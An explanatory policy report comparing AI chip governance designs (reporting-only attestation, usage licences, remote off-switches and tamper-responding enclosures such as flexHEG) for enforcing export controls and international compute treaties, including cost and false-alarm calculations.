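# AI chip off-switches and usage licences compared with chips that only report

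## What an AI chip can report and what it can refuse to do

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to train or run large AI models. Developers of the most advanced models use tens of thousands of them, and a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, control their design and manufacture. That makes the chips one of the few parts of AI development that a government can count, track or withhold. Researchers have also proposed building rules into the chips themselves. Some proposals include an off-switch, meaning any feature that lets an outside party stop a chip. Others would only have chips produce evidence of where they are and how their owners use them, and would leave the response to governments.

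Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI chips in a data centre abroad, and an authority has limited each training run there to an agreed amount of computation. The authority might be the government of the country that sold the chips, or an inspectorate under a treaty. The company then starts a run that will exceed the limit.

Reporting-only chips keep working even if a company does more computing than it declared. In a data centre with 10,000 of them, each chip counts its operations, signs the count and sends it to a verifier, who adds up the counts and finds the excess. The authority then has evidence, but any response, such as an inspection or a ban on further sales, happens outside the data centre while the run continues. The company could also stop sending reports. The authority would notice the gap, but it would have to work out whether a violation or a broken cable caused it.

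Under offline licensing, each chip needs a usage licence, a signed digital message that lets one chip run for a set amount of time or work. The example licence in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. A chip running at one to two billion cycles a second would use that up in about six to twelve days. To stop the run, the authority withholds the next licence, and the chips halt when their current licences run out, or later if the company has saved up spare ones. The authority still needs evidence to justify withholding a licence, unless it licenses so little use that the chips together could never exceed the limit.

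With remote disablement, the authority sends a signed command that switches off every chip that receives it, possibly within seconds. A company can block the command by disconnecting its chips from the network. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, prefers expiring licences because no "off" signal can reliably reach shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places.

A tamper response would do nothing so far, because the company has broken a rule without touching the hardware. It starts when technicians open the casing to disconnect the meter or bypass the licence check. Sensors detect the intrusion, and the device either erases its secret keys or disables itself by blowing microscopic fuses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes both responses. Blowing the fuses makes the chip permanently unusable. If the chip loses only its signing key, it may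 still compute, but it can no longer produce valid reports, so the tampering shows.

### The parts that the designs share

A chip's signed records rely on public-key cryptography, in which a computer generates two linked numbers, a private key that its owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The owner runs a message and the private key through an algorithm to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can then check that this exact message came from the holder of the private key. If one character has changed, the check fails. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the US government's specification, a recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, because the signer cannot easily disown it. An inspector could therefore show a chip's signed record to other governments instead of asking them to take the inspector's word. The signature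 proves which key signed the record, but not that the meter's readings were accurate.

A reporting chip signs its reports with its own private key, and outsiders check the signatures. A licensed chip checks signatures itself, using the public key of the key holder, the person or body whose private key signs usage licences or disabling commands. If every reporting chip has its own key, a thief who extracts one can forge only that chip's reports, whereas a thief who steals the key holder's private key can write licences for every chip that accepts signatures from that key. Petrie suggests quorum signing as one defence, under which a licence is valid only if at least k of n key holders sign it, for instance two thirds of the approved regulators.

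None of this helps if the owner can replace the software that does the counting and checking. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip powers up, it checks for the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware, and won't start without a valid one. An owner could still try to install an older version that is properly signed but lacks the new controls, so designers add rollback protection, which uses a counter that can only go up to record the oldest version the chip will accept.

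That counter has to survive a power cut, so the designs need non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. The same memory can hold a unique device identity and a list of used licences, so that nobody can use a licence twice. Without an identity that is hard to alter, one licence could unlock thousands of chips, and one compliant chip could send reports for a thousand hidden ones.

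Much of the technology needed for this already exists. Petrie infers from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has secure boot, rollback protection and the secure memory that rollback protection requires, though it is unclear how much of that memory is free. Ansari reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, found counters on the H100 for operations, data traffic and power. Nvidia's engineers built those counters for debugging, and an owner can access them through the firmware, so Ansari rates them the weakest basis for a meter that must resist tampering by the chip's owner.

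An attestation is a statement about a chip's identity, software or state, signed with a secret key held in the chip. The terms used to describe the process come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. An "attester" (here, the chip) produces evidence, a "verifier" compares it with expected values, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide what to do. The verifier must also check that the evidence is fresh, commonly by sending the chip a random number that it must include in its signed answer, so that an old answer can't be reused.

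The same exchange can show roughly where a chip is. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe servers at known locations that send a chip a challenge and time its signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip is at most ct/2 from the server, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. Signals in real networks travel slower than light and take indirect routes, so the chip is closer than this limit, and a slow reply proves very little.

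Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia offers free to data centre operators, is a commercial service that works along these lines. It collects measurements signed by the chip, compares them with reference values on a remote server, and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. The software on the customer's machine is read-only. When Nvidia announced the service, it stressed that customers choose whether to install it and that its chips contain no kill switches. The service has obvious gaps as a model for arms control. A smuggler would not install it. Attestation covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not the H100's. The check concerns the chip's authenticity and configuration, not whether a training run was permitted. Nvidia is also both the manufacturer and the verifier, which a rival state might not accept.

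### Evidence, enforcement and failure

O'Gara and colleagues separate mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from mechanisms that enforce a rule. In the attestation standard's terms, a reporting-only chip is only an attester, and the relying party is a government, which responds with its ordinary tools. With an off-switch, the chip itself carries out part of the response.

Engineers need to make only a small change to give a reporting-only chip an off-switch. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog timer in a protected part of a computer, which forces a reboot unless it regularly receives fresh proof that the system is healthy. If the timer halted the computer instead of rebooting it, the attestation scheme would become an off-switch. A buyer who accepts a reporting-only chip therefore has reason to ask who can update its firmware.

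Controls also differ in what happens when they break. A control fails open if the chip keeps working, and fails closed if the chip stops. Reporting and remote commands fail open, while offline licensing fails closed.

| Design | Who acts on a violation | Channel needed | If the channel is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting-only chip | Governments, once a verifier has checked the evidence | A regular path for reports; a live connection for location checks | The chip keeps working and the evidence stops, which is itself a warning |
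| Usage licence | The key holder, by withholding the next licence | Occasional delivery, by network or by hand | The chip works until its licence runs out, then halts |
| Remote command | The key holder, by sending the command | A live connection at the moment of the command | The chip keeps working |
| Tamper response | The device, on sensing physical interference | None | No effect, since sensor and response are both inside the device |

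If a chip disables itself when it detects tampering, a false alarm will shut down a lawful owner's chip, and a missed attack will leave a violator's chip running.

An owner who means to break the rule has an incentive to cut the cable to a control that fails open. A control that fails closed removes that incentive but gives attackers a new one, because anyone who can interrupt the supply of licences can stop a lawful data centre. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup ways to deliver them. Petrie also notes that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would disable the chips permanently, so the key holder needs to keep copies in several places and guard each one against theft.

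### Smugglers and treaty partners

Most of these designs grew out of American export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. When the Commerce Department tightened the rules a year later, it asked for hardware features that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some restrictions.

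In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, in which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers introduced the idea of "on-chip governance mechanisms". Their proposal combined reporting with refusal: users would make verifiable claims about their computing, and a hardened security module would block any chip without valid firmware and, where required, a current operating licence. They estimated that this would take leading firms 18 months to four years of work. The near-term use was enforcing export controls, with international agreements to come later. In the same year, a RAND study by Kulp and colleagues proposed offline licensing and a "fixed set", a restriction on networking that would stop owners from joining chips into large clusters. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), that study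 was also mainly about strengthening export controls, with checking multilateral agreements as a further use.

In export control, the seller's government is trying to stop smugglers. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, but investigators may need years to expose it. Even a coarse location check would help, because the authority mostly needs to know whether a chip has left the countries where it is allowed. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require companies to verify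 that AI chips stay in authorised locations. The seller's government also has leverage at the time of sale, when it can insist on a feature and decide who holds the keys.

A mutual treaty removes most of those advantages, because its members lawfully own chips at home and distrust one another. Knowing that a chip is in China or the United States is of little use when it is supposed to be there. Each member wants to know what the others' chips are computing and whether they have chips they haven't declared. No member is the obvious choice to hold the keys. Chips already in use also can't be equipped at the point of sale. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), fitting them with a tamper-proof enclosure and a trusted processor might take one to two years of development and another year of production, and inspectors would have to find the chips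 first.

The opponent is also different. Petrie designs mainly against a clandestine private project with a billion dollars, and treats a state that openly tries to unlock its chips as the more ambitious case. A smuggler has to stay hidden, so a seal that shows tampering can deter smuggling where inspectors can visit. CNAS recommends such tamper-evident chips as the next step for that situation. Ansari favours the same standard for treaties, by analogy with nuclear inspection. The standard is suited to deterring a state that wants to cheat secretly while remaining a member. In a breakout, a state deliberately violates a treaty it has joined, either openly or in a way that is soon discovered. It no longer cares whether the seal is intact, so only a lock that its laboratories cannot break would still restrict the chips.

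Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones treaties need most, including on-chip meters and built-in off-switches, are the least mature. Cruder facts, such as the amount, allocation and location of computing resources, can be verified now or in the near future, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). For more detailed treaty rules, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) outlines a scheme that combines narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres with a mutually verified data centre that can run checks without exposing either side's secrets. It judges this possible within a few years, given a serious effort. The evidence would then not have to come only from inside a chip designed by one side's companies, and rivals could examine the checking equipment together before relying on it.

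## The case for chips that disable themselves when tampered with

Engineers can build a tamper response into a chip without adding usage licences or remote commands. Such a chip runs whatever its owner wants, for as long as the owner wants, and erases its keys or stops only when its own sensors detect someone interfering with the hardware. In Petrie's embedded off-switch design, by contrast, thousands of small blocks throughout each chip check for a valid usage licence.

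Supporters argue that a self-contained tamper response removes the risk of coercion. A government that signs licences for foreign data centres could threaten to close them in a dispute unrelated to AI. It can't make that threat if the chips need no permission to run and nobody can send them a stop signal. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore keep the tamper detector separate from the parts that communicate with the outside world, so that nobody can set it off remotely. They argue that chips set up only for verification give states no new coercive power.

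The design also makes a chip's reports harder to forge. An owner who copied the chip's signing key could forge them, but if opening the chip destroys the key, a fresh signature shows that the chip is intact. IBM used this reasoning in its security policy for the 4758, a tamper-responding card introduced in 1997. A signature from a key certified as belonging to an untampered card must come from that card, running the stated software, unless the software gave the key away. The same exception applies to AI chips, because sensors in the casing can detect drilling but not a firmware bug that leaks the key.

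### From the casing to the trigger

The protection starts with an enclosure around a single chip, a circuit board, a tray of several chips or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare these sizes in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Engineers can deploy a large enclosure sooner because it doesn't have to fit one particular chip, but a single breach exposes every chip inside. Repairs are another risk, because someone could tamper with the chips whenever a technician opens the enclosure, and hardware fails often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare chips so that a unit can keep working when a few fail.

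Heat is the other difficulty. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and O'Gara and colleagues note that AI chips run much hotter than the hardware that secure enclosures traditionally protect. Air could pass through a metallised foam that blocks any straight path for a probe, or liquid could circulate in a closed loop inside the casing and carry heat to its wall.

A fine conductive mesh runs through the enclosure wall, and a circuit continuously measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill cuts or displaces a wire. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect, though Petrie and Aarne caution that tests of one prototype have used only metallic probes. Other sensors detect radiation, lasers, sudden voltage changes and unusual temperatures. A battery keeps all the sensors running so that an attacker can't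 disable them by unplugging the device.

A physically unclonable function is one alternative that needs no battery. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in an object, in this case the mesh, so damage to the mesh makes the key impossible to recompute. However, deriving the key can take seconds, while active sensors can react within milliseconds, so a fast attack might succeed unless the device has both the function and active sensors.

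A small guarding processor shares the enclosure with the AI chip. It measures the chip's work, checks it against the rules and signs the reports. The trigger, which connects the sensors to the response, is a separate circuit because the guarding processor has to read messages and accept software updates, which could let a hacker in. If the guarding processor also controlled the trigger, a hacker who took it over could order a whole fleet of chips to destroy themselves. Petrie and Aarne would let each of several sensors fire the trigger on its own, so that disabling one would not defeat the system. Once triggered, the response has to finish before the attacker reaches the key or the guarding processor.

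### Security modules as a working precedent

A tamper-evident device helps only if somebody inspects it, whereas a tamper-responding device acts immediately, even if nobody is present. Companies and governments already use both kinds as security modules, which store cryptographic keys and do calculations with them.

The US government's standard for these modules is FIPS 140-3, published as NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). It has four levels, and AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a chipmaker's guide to the standard, describes the physical requirements for each:

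- **Level 1** requires ordinary production-grade components.
- **Level 2** adds tamper evidence and an opaque covering.
- **Level 3** adds a strong enclosure that detects and responds to tampering at removable covers and doors. The response should erase unprotected secrets immediately.
- **Level 4** extends detection and response to the entire enclosure and adds protection against deliberately induced faults.

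In November 1998, IBM's 4758 became the first product to reach Level 4, under an earlier version of the standard. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, IBM said the card erased its secrets whenever it sensed penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme heat or cold. NIST's *Certificate #4079* records that a successor, the 4769, also reached Level 4. The certificate is now on NIST's historical list, but only because the version of the standard it was issued under has expired. In the 4769's manual, IBM warns that if tampering or an accident triggers any sensor, the card erases its device key and becomes permanently inoperable. Commercial products have therefore been able to sense tampering and permanently disable themselves for more than 25 years.

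The precedent is weaker for attacks by governments. NIST names hackers, political activists and economic competitors as the attackers it has in mind, and adds that meeting the standard does not prove that a module is secure. Petrie and Aarne found four Level 4 devices on sale in 2025 and knew of no public break of any of them. They still judge that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because a spy stealing a model may need to open only one device, while a state escaping a limit on training would have to open thousands. An enclosure that is expensive to defeat could therefore make smuggling unprofitable and still fail against a treaty member with a national laboratory.

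AI security is also creating demand for better enclosures. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that can protect a developer's models even when someone physically attacks the hardware. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance for this reason, whatever happens with treaties.

### What flexHEG adds

The most detailed design of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which grew out of a concept by the researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned three reports on it, published in 2025. The guarding processor, or "guarantee processor", would have an open-source design that outsiders could inspect. It would sit between the AI chip and the rest of the data centre, for instance in the component that connects the chip to the network, and could read the chip's memory, network traffic and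 power use.

A guarantee processor would, for example, count the operations used to train a model. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If chip A added B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would count its own work twice and get 5,000. Each guarantee processor therefore keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed, and sends the full list with the data. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange. The owner can then prove to a verifier that the total stayed below a limit, without revealing the exact number or anything about the model.

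The processor could also check the AI chip's results by recomputing a random sample of them. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so a processor with about 1/192 of the chip's computing power could double-check the work of one unit.

FlexHEG can be set to report or to enforce rules. In the reporting setting, the device signs statements about its work, and the owner decides whether to send them. In the enforcing setting, it also blocks work that breaks the rules, for example by halting any training run that reaches 10^26 operations. An owner might try to pass off the rest of a halted run as a new one, so the device could refuse to load outside data until three months after an auditor first recorded it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a run of 10^27 operations would then take at least 30 months.

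Software updates can change the rules, but the device accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have signed it. If the device only reports, it is safe to let owners ignore an update, because each report shows which version of the rules the device used. But if the device enforces the rules, an owner could escape a new rule by never installing the update. Petrie and colleagues therefore describe an optional deadline, where the guarantee processor blocks the chip unless the owner installs an update every three months, for example.

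With that deadline, flexHEG becomes offline licensing, because the parties who sign updates could stop every chip by refusing to sign any. The claim that the chip takes no orders from outside therefore holds only when the device reports and nobody can force an update on it. Petrie and colleagues come close to saying this. Dalrymple's concept called for permanent limits on what future updates could do, so that nobody could later add a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably could not achieve this, and that verification without forced updates was likely the best way to keep to the spirit of the concept.

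Timing is also a constraint. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips with flexHEG built in would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after design work starts. Adding flexHEG to existing hardware might take two to four years if integration is easy.

### Four possible responses

A device that detects interference could slow down, halt until someone inspects it, erase its attestation key or destroy the chip.

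| Response | What the owner loses | What a remote verifier sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Computing speed | Reports continue | An intruder who reaches the speed control can remove it |
| Halt until inspected | All use of the chip until an inspector restarts it | The chip reports a halt or goes silent | Whoever approves restarts gains power over the owner |
| Erase the attestation key | The ability to prove anything about the chip | Silence | The chip still computes |
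| Destroy the chip | The chip | Silence | A false alarm is irreversible |

Slowing the chip down suits doubtful cases, such as network data that fails an authenticity check, because a false alarm does little harm. It works poorly against someone drilling into the hardware, who may be about to disable whatever is limiting the speed. Halting the chip until it is inspected is a stronger response, but inspectors can then keep a lawful data centre closed by delaying their visits, which brings back some of the coercion this design is meant to avoid.

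A chip that has lost only its key can go on training models, but it can no longer answer the verifier's challenges. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every chip send frequent "all OK" signals and that investigators follow up whenever one fails to arrive. The verifier can't tell remotely whether the owner drilled into the chip, a power fault burned it out or someone stole it. The verifier therefore has to count the chip as missing and assume that it may be doing forbidden work.

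Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "missing chips problem", in which a treaty member lets some chips disappear and plausibly claims that it lost them. One remedy they offer is to deny the missing chips an operating licence, but that requires an off-switch. Without one, the verifier has to rely on inspection. A treaty could require owners to hand over every chip that has stopped reporting, and treat any they can't produce as a possible violation.

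IBM's cards avoid the problem because they can't run without their device key. An AI chip could work the same way if its firmware were encrypted under a key that tampering destroys. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this would stop a sophisticated attacker, because one copy of the decrypted firmware, perhaps obtained from a disloyal employee of the manufacturer, would be enough to unlock every device.

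Destroying the chip removes that possibility. A bank of capacitors could send a damaging surge through the chip, and engineers could add one to existing hardware without changing the chip. Antifuses, microscopic links that a high voltage closes permanently, could disable a chip in thousands or millions of places, but designers have to include them from the start. A more experimental method coats the chip with nanothermite, which burns intensely when ignited by a small electrical pulse.

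Petrie and Aarne argue that whether a chip needs to disable itself depends on what its owner has promised. If a verifier only needs trustworthy reports, tamper evidence is enough, provided that nobody can break into many devices unnoticed. If the owner has promised not to use the chips in certain ways, the device has to destroy the chip when someone tampers with it, because an owner who openly breaks that promise won't mind losing the ability to report. Their development plan, which would cost $10 million to $100 million, nonetheless begins with a tamper-evident enclosure that data centres could use within one to three years. They treat an enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state as a possible separate project. For the next few years, then, the design is more useful for protecting evidence than for preventing prohibited uses.

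### A false-alarm calculation

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare but don't say how rare. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose a country has one million AI chips, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a false trigger:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 chips lost per year

Over five years the country would lose about 5,000 chips, or 0.5% of the total. That expense looks tolerable, since Petrie and Aarne guess that the system would typically become a significant burden for AI developers once it raised their costs by 1% to 2%.

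The damage to the evidence could be worse. If false triggers erase keys and leave the chips running, the verifier has about three new silent chips to investigate every day. Two years of false triggers would silence about 2,000 chips, roughly the 2,048 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. A state could hide stolen or altered chips among them. A sudden extra 500 in one year would stand out, however, if false triggers were independent of one another, because the yearly total would usually fall within about 60 of 1,000. But the verifier would first have to learn the normal rate, and a state that cheated from the start could have its violations counted as part of that rate.

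A false-trigger rate of 0.1% is also demanding. If any one of a device's ten sensors can fire the trigger, each sensor must have a false-trigger rate of about 0.01%. If 72 chips share an enclosure and the 0.1% applies to the enclosure, the average loss in the example is still 1,000 chips a year, but it comes in about 14 incidents that each disable 72 chips.

### Objections and replies

Existing tamper-responding devices can be disabled by accident. IBM tells customers to keep the 4769 within set temperature limits and never to remove its battery power, because either mistake can disable the card permanently. A company might accept that risk for a few cards in a server room, but it would be more reluctant to accept it for hundreds of thousands of expensive chips that workers must ship, store and install. Designers could reduce these losses by matching the response to the evidence of tampering,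 so that an unusual temperature would only halt the chip or erase its key, and the chip would destroy itself only if its protective mesh were cut.

The same precaution helps against an outside attacker. A self-contained trigger does not respond to messages, but it does respond to physical conditions, and an attacker can change some of those remotely. If heat alone caused destruction, a hacker could destroy every chip in a data centre by shutting down its cooling system. Requiring a damaged casing as well would force a saboteur to reach the enclosures one by one. The drawback is that an owner who found a way in without damaging the mesh would face only the milder response.

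Petrie and Aarne also warn that a state helping to design the device might build in a hidden flaw that a signal or timer activates later. The flaw could disable chips openly or introduce subtle errors into their work, as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian centrifuges. Outside experts can check a processor design after it is published, but Petrie and Aarne say physical defences are a less established science and harder to verify. They suggest that rival blocs could design the enclosure together and justify every choice to each other, or that each bloc could build its own enclosure, one inside the other. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, partly by tampering with them to see whether they disable themselves. If 1,000 devices were compromised and inspectors tested one device in every 1,000, there would be a 63% chance that the sample included at least one compromised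 device (1 − 0.999^1000), though the testers would still have to recognise the flaw.

The false-alarm rates of nested enclosures add up, because either enclosure can raise a false alarm. If both can destroy the chip, each bloc has also placed a possible weapon inside the other's data centres. Key erasure is safer in this respect, because a hidden trigger would then stop the victim's chips from reporting but not from computing.

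The last objection is that if the rules are fixed at manufacture and nobody outside can change the device, nobody can correct an oversensitive sensor or repair a flaw that an attacker has found. Supporters can reply that only the sensors and trigger need to be permanent, since their task is simple. Updates that owners are free to refuse could still change the rules for measuring and reporting, and a verifier would give less weight to reports made under an outdated version. This keeps outsiders from controlling the chips, but an owner who installs every update, leaves the casing alone and trains a forbidden model will never set off the tamper response, and the only consequence inside the data centre will be an accurate report.

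## The case for chips that only report

Supporters of reporting-only chips want the hardware to report accurately and do nothing more. If outsiders have no way to stop the chips, a hostile government that takes over the reporting system can't use it to shut down data centres. A hacker who broke into the verifier's computers could read old reports or falsify the verifier's conclusions, but the chips would keep working. Bugs also do less harm, because a bug in reporting software may send an inspector on a wasted trip, while one in a licence check can halt a lawful company's work.

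*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name by the American advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, applies this argument to smuggling. A chip that answers location checks would keep working as before even if someone moved it to another country, and the checks would not reveal which models it was training. The group adds that a software update is enough to add the checks, so they could cover chips that companies have already bought.

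Reporting also meets less resistance from industry. Nvidia rejects kill switches but distributes its own reporting software. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes a sales executive at an American reseller as saying that its customers in Malaysia would readily adopt the software if it helped them get approval to buy chips. Such buyers would accept monitoring in exchange for hardware, but a treaty member that already owns its chips would need a different reward, such as equally good reports from its rivals.

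The reports matter only if someone responds to them. A government that learns of smuggled chips can prosecute the seller, and treaty members that learn of a forbidden training run can impose sanctions, though perhaps not in time to stop it.

### One reporting cycle

When a treaty member has declared a chip to an inspectorate, the inspectorate's server acts as the verifier. It looks up the chip in an inventory, then sends the chip a random number and a list of the facts to report. A protected processor on or beside the chip reads the chip's unique identity, the record of which firmware loaded at start-up, and the meters that have been running since the last report. It then joins these facts to the random number and signs the whole message with its private key.

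The chip's reply leaves through the owner's network, so the owner can hold it back but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. If both sides have agreed on a fixed, readable format, the owner can also check that the reply contains nothing extra before releasing it.

The verifier checks the signature against the key on file for that chip and confirms that the random number is the one it just sent. It checks the firmware against an approved list. It then subtracts the previous meter readings from the new ones and compares the difference with what the owner has declared. The treaty's member governments receive the result, which may be only a pass, a failure or a note that no answer came.

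| Content of a report | What the verifier can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The signing key belongs to a chip in the inventory | Whether someone has copied the key |
| Firmware version | The chip started with approved code | Whether the approved code has a flaw |
| Rough location | The chip is within some distance of a known server | Which building it is in |
| Usage totals | How much work the chip has done since the last report | What the work was for |
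| Facts about a workload | For example, how many chips shared a training run | Whether the owner has split one run into several |

Export controls have made location the most discussed item on this list. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CAIS Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. Either is enough to show that a chip is still in Malaysia and not in China. Location would help much less under a treaty, because a member could move chips from a declared data hall to a secret one in the same city with little change in their reported location. Location also does not reveal who is using a chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),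 treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. A location check would not detect a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet.

The owner can keep most secrets out of the reports. As in flexHEG, a chip can prove that its total is below a limit without revealing the total. It can also report a region instead of a city. For facts about a workload, it can send a hash, a short string computed from a much longer file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can practically work back from the hash to the file.

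Suppose the chip hashes a copy of the model at the end of each day's training and signs the result. The inspectorate stores the hashes, which reveal nothing about the model. If it later doubts the owner's account, it can ask for two consecutive copies and the training data used between them. It recomputes the hashes to confirm it has the right copies, then repeats that day's training to see whether the first copy turns into the second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this kind of partial re-running in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the owner's secrets, but calls such a facility "a tall order". Without one, the owner would have to show the model to inspectors directly or leave their doubts unresolved.

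### Silence as a warning

An owner can hide a violation by unplugging the chip or blocking its messages. Reporting schemes therefore need a rule, agreed in advance, that a missing report counts as a warning sign and the owner has to explain it.

Since some gaps in reporting have innocent causes, each gap could trigger a series of steps with deadlines: a repeated challenge, a written explanation, and then an inspection. The inspectors need a declared inventory that lists each chip's serial number and the building where it should be.

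In a hypothetical case, a treaty member has declared 100,000 chips, and 600 of them fail to report one month. The member explains that 400 are behind a faulty network switch, 150 have burned out and 50 are being moved to another site. The 400 should start reporting again once technicians replace the switch, and the member should be able to produce 150 dead chips with the right serial numbers. If the last 50 never arrive, inspectors can tell other governments that the member has failed to account for 50 declared chips, without having to prove what happened to them.

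How much this matters depends on what the missing chips could do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, a verifier checks it, and the owner then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and in practice might manage 40% of that. A forbidden run of 10^26 operations would then take:

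10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

Fifty missing chips supply 36,000 chip-hours a month, so they would need about 160 years to finish a training run that 10,000 chips could finish in less than ten months. Inspectors could reasonably give a member several weeks to find 50 missing chips, but not 10,000. They would also have to add up the missing chips across all sites, because developers can increasingly spread one training run across several data centres.

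Secure facilities are often deliberately kept off outside networks, so chips there cannot report. CAIS Action Fund points out that the bill would let these facilities use on-site audits or inventories instead. A treaty could make the same exception for military data centres, but members would then have to admit foreign inspectors to the places where they least want them.

### Fleet Intelligence as a working example

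Nvidia announced the software that became Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 and released it for general use in 2026. By the end of November it covered more than 100,000 chips, according to Nvidia, which now plans to require it for cloud companies outside the United States.

A customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server and enrols it with a token. The agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service, and the server appears on the customer's dashboard within about five minutes. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects, including each chip's serial number and firmware version, the server's public internet address, temperatures, power and energy use, memory in use and the traffic between chips.

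The agent also records how much of the time the tensor cores, which do most of the arithmetic in AI, are busy, and it separates their work by number format. Nvidia says integer activity is useful for tuning quantized inference, which means running finished models in a compressed form, and half-precision activity is useful for analysing both training and inference. Someone who had these figures and data on the traffic between chips could often make a good guess at what a data centre was doing.

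The data passes through Nvidia's servers to an online portal, where the customer can view it and download reports. Nvidia also gathers anonymous information about faults from all its customers to learn to predict failures. No government receives a standing feed of the data. Nvidia presents the tool as a way for customers to prove the identity and location of their chips during audits by US export officials.

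Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence monitoring is voluntary, and the customer controls most of it. According to its user guide, customers can revoke enrolment tokens, mute alerts for the whole fleet and decide how long the service keeps their data, with 365 days as the default. They also assign their own machines to "compute zones", which can represent a data centre, a state or a country. These options are sensible for a manager looking for faulty hardware, but a distrustful rival could not rely on a location label that the owner chose or on records that the owner could set to expire.

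The usage figures have a similar weakness. Nvidia says the chip signs the measurements that confirm its authenticity and configuration, but the usage figures come from monitoring software on the customer's server. An owner who controls the server could write a fake version of that software that sends invented numbers. The energy meter also resets to zero whenever someone reloads the driver, so an inspector could not treat it as a running total. To serve as evidence between rivals, the system would need meters inside the protected processor, signatures on every figure, records that the owner can't erase, and a verifier that both sides accept.

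### CSET's findings on tracking

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which studies whether location checks would help the United States catch smugglers but does not deal with treaties. The researchers judged each method by whether outsiders can verify its results, how accurate and secure it is, and whether inspectors can repeat it. Physical inspections and "ping-based" checks (CSET's term for timed challenges) did best. They rated ping-based checks as more robust than other ways of locating chips remotely, inventory software, and inspections by post or video.

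They concluded that the United States could deploy location checks for a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Ping-based checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET recommends backing up the pings with a small number of inspections.

IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* gave a less guarded estimate, that a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Enforcement may well cost more than the software, because an agency also has to know where hundreds of thousands of chips are supposed to be and send people to investigate when a chip's response looks wrong. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which would do this work, as extremely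 short of resources.

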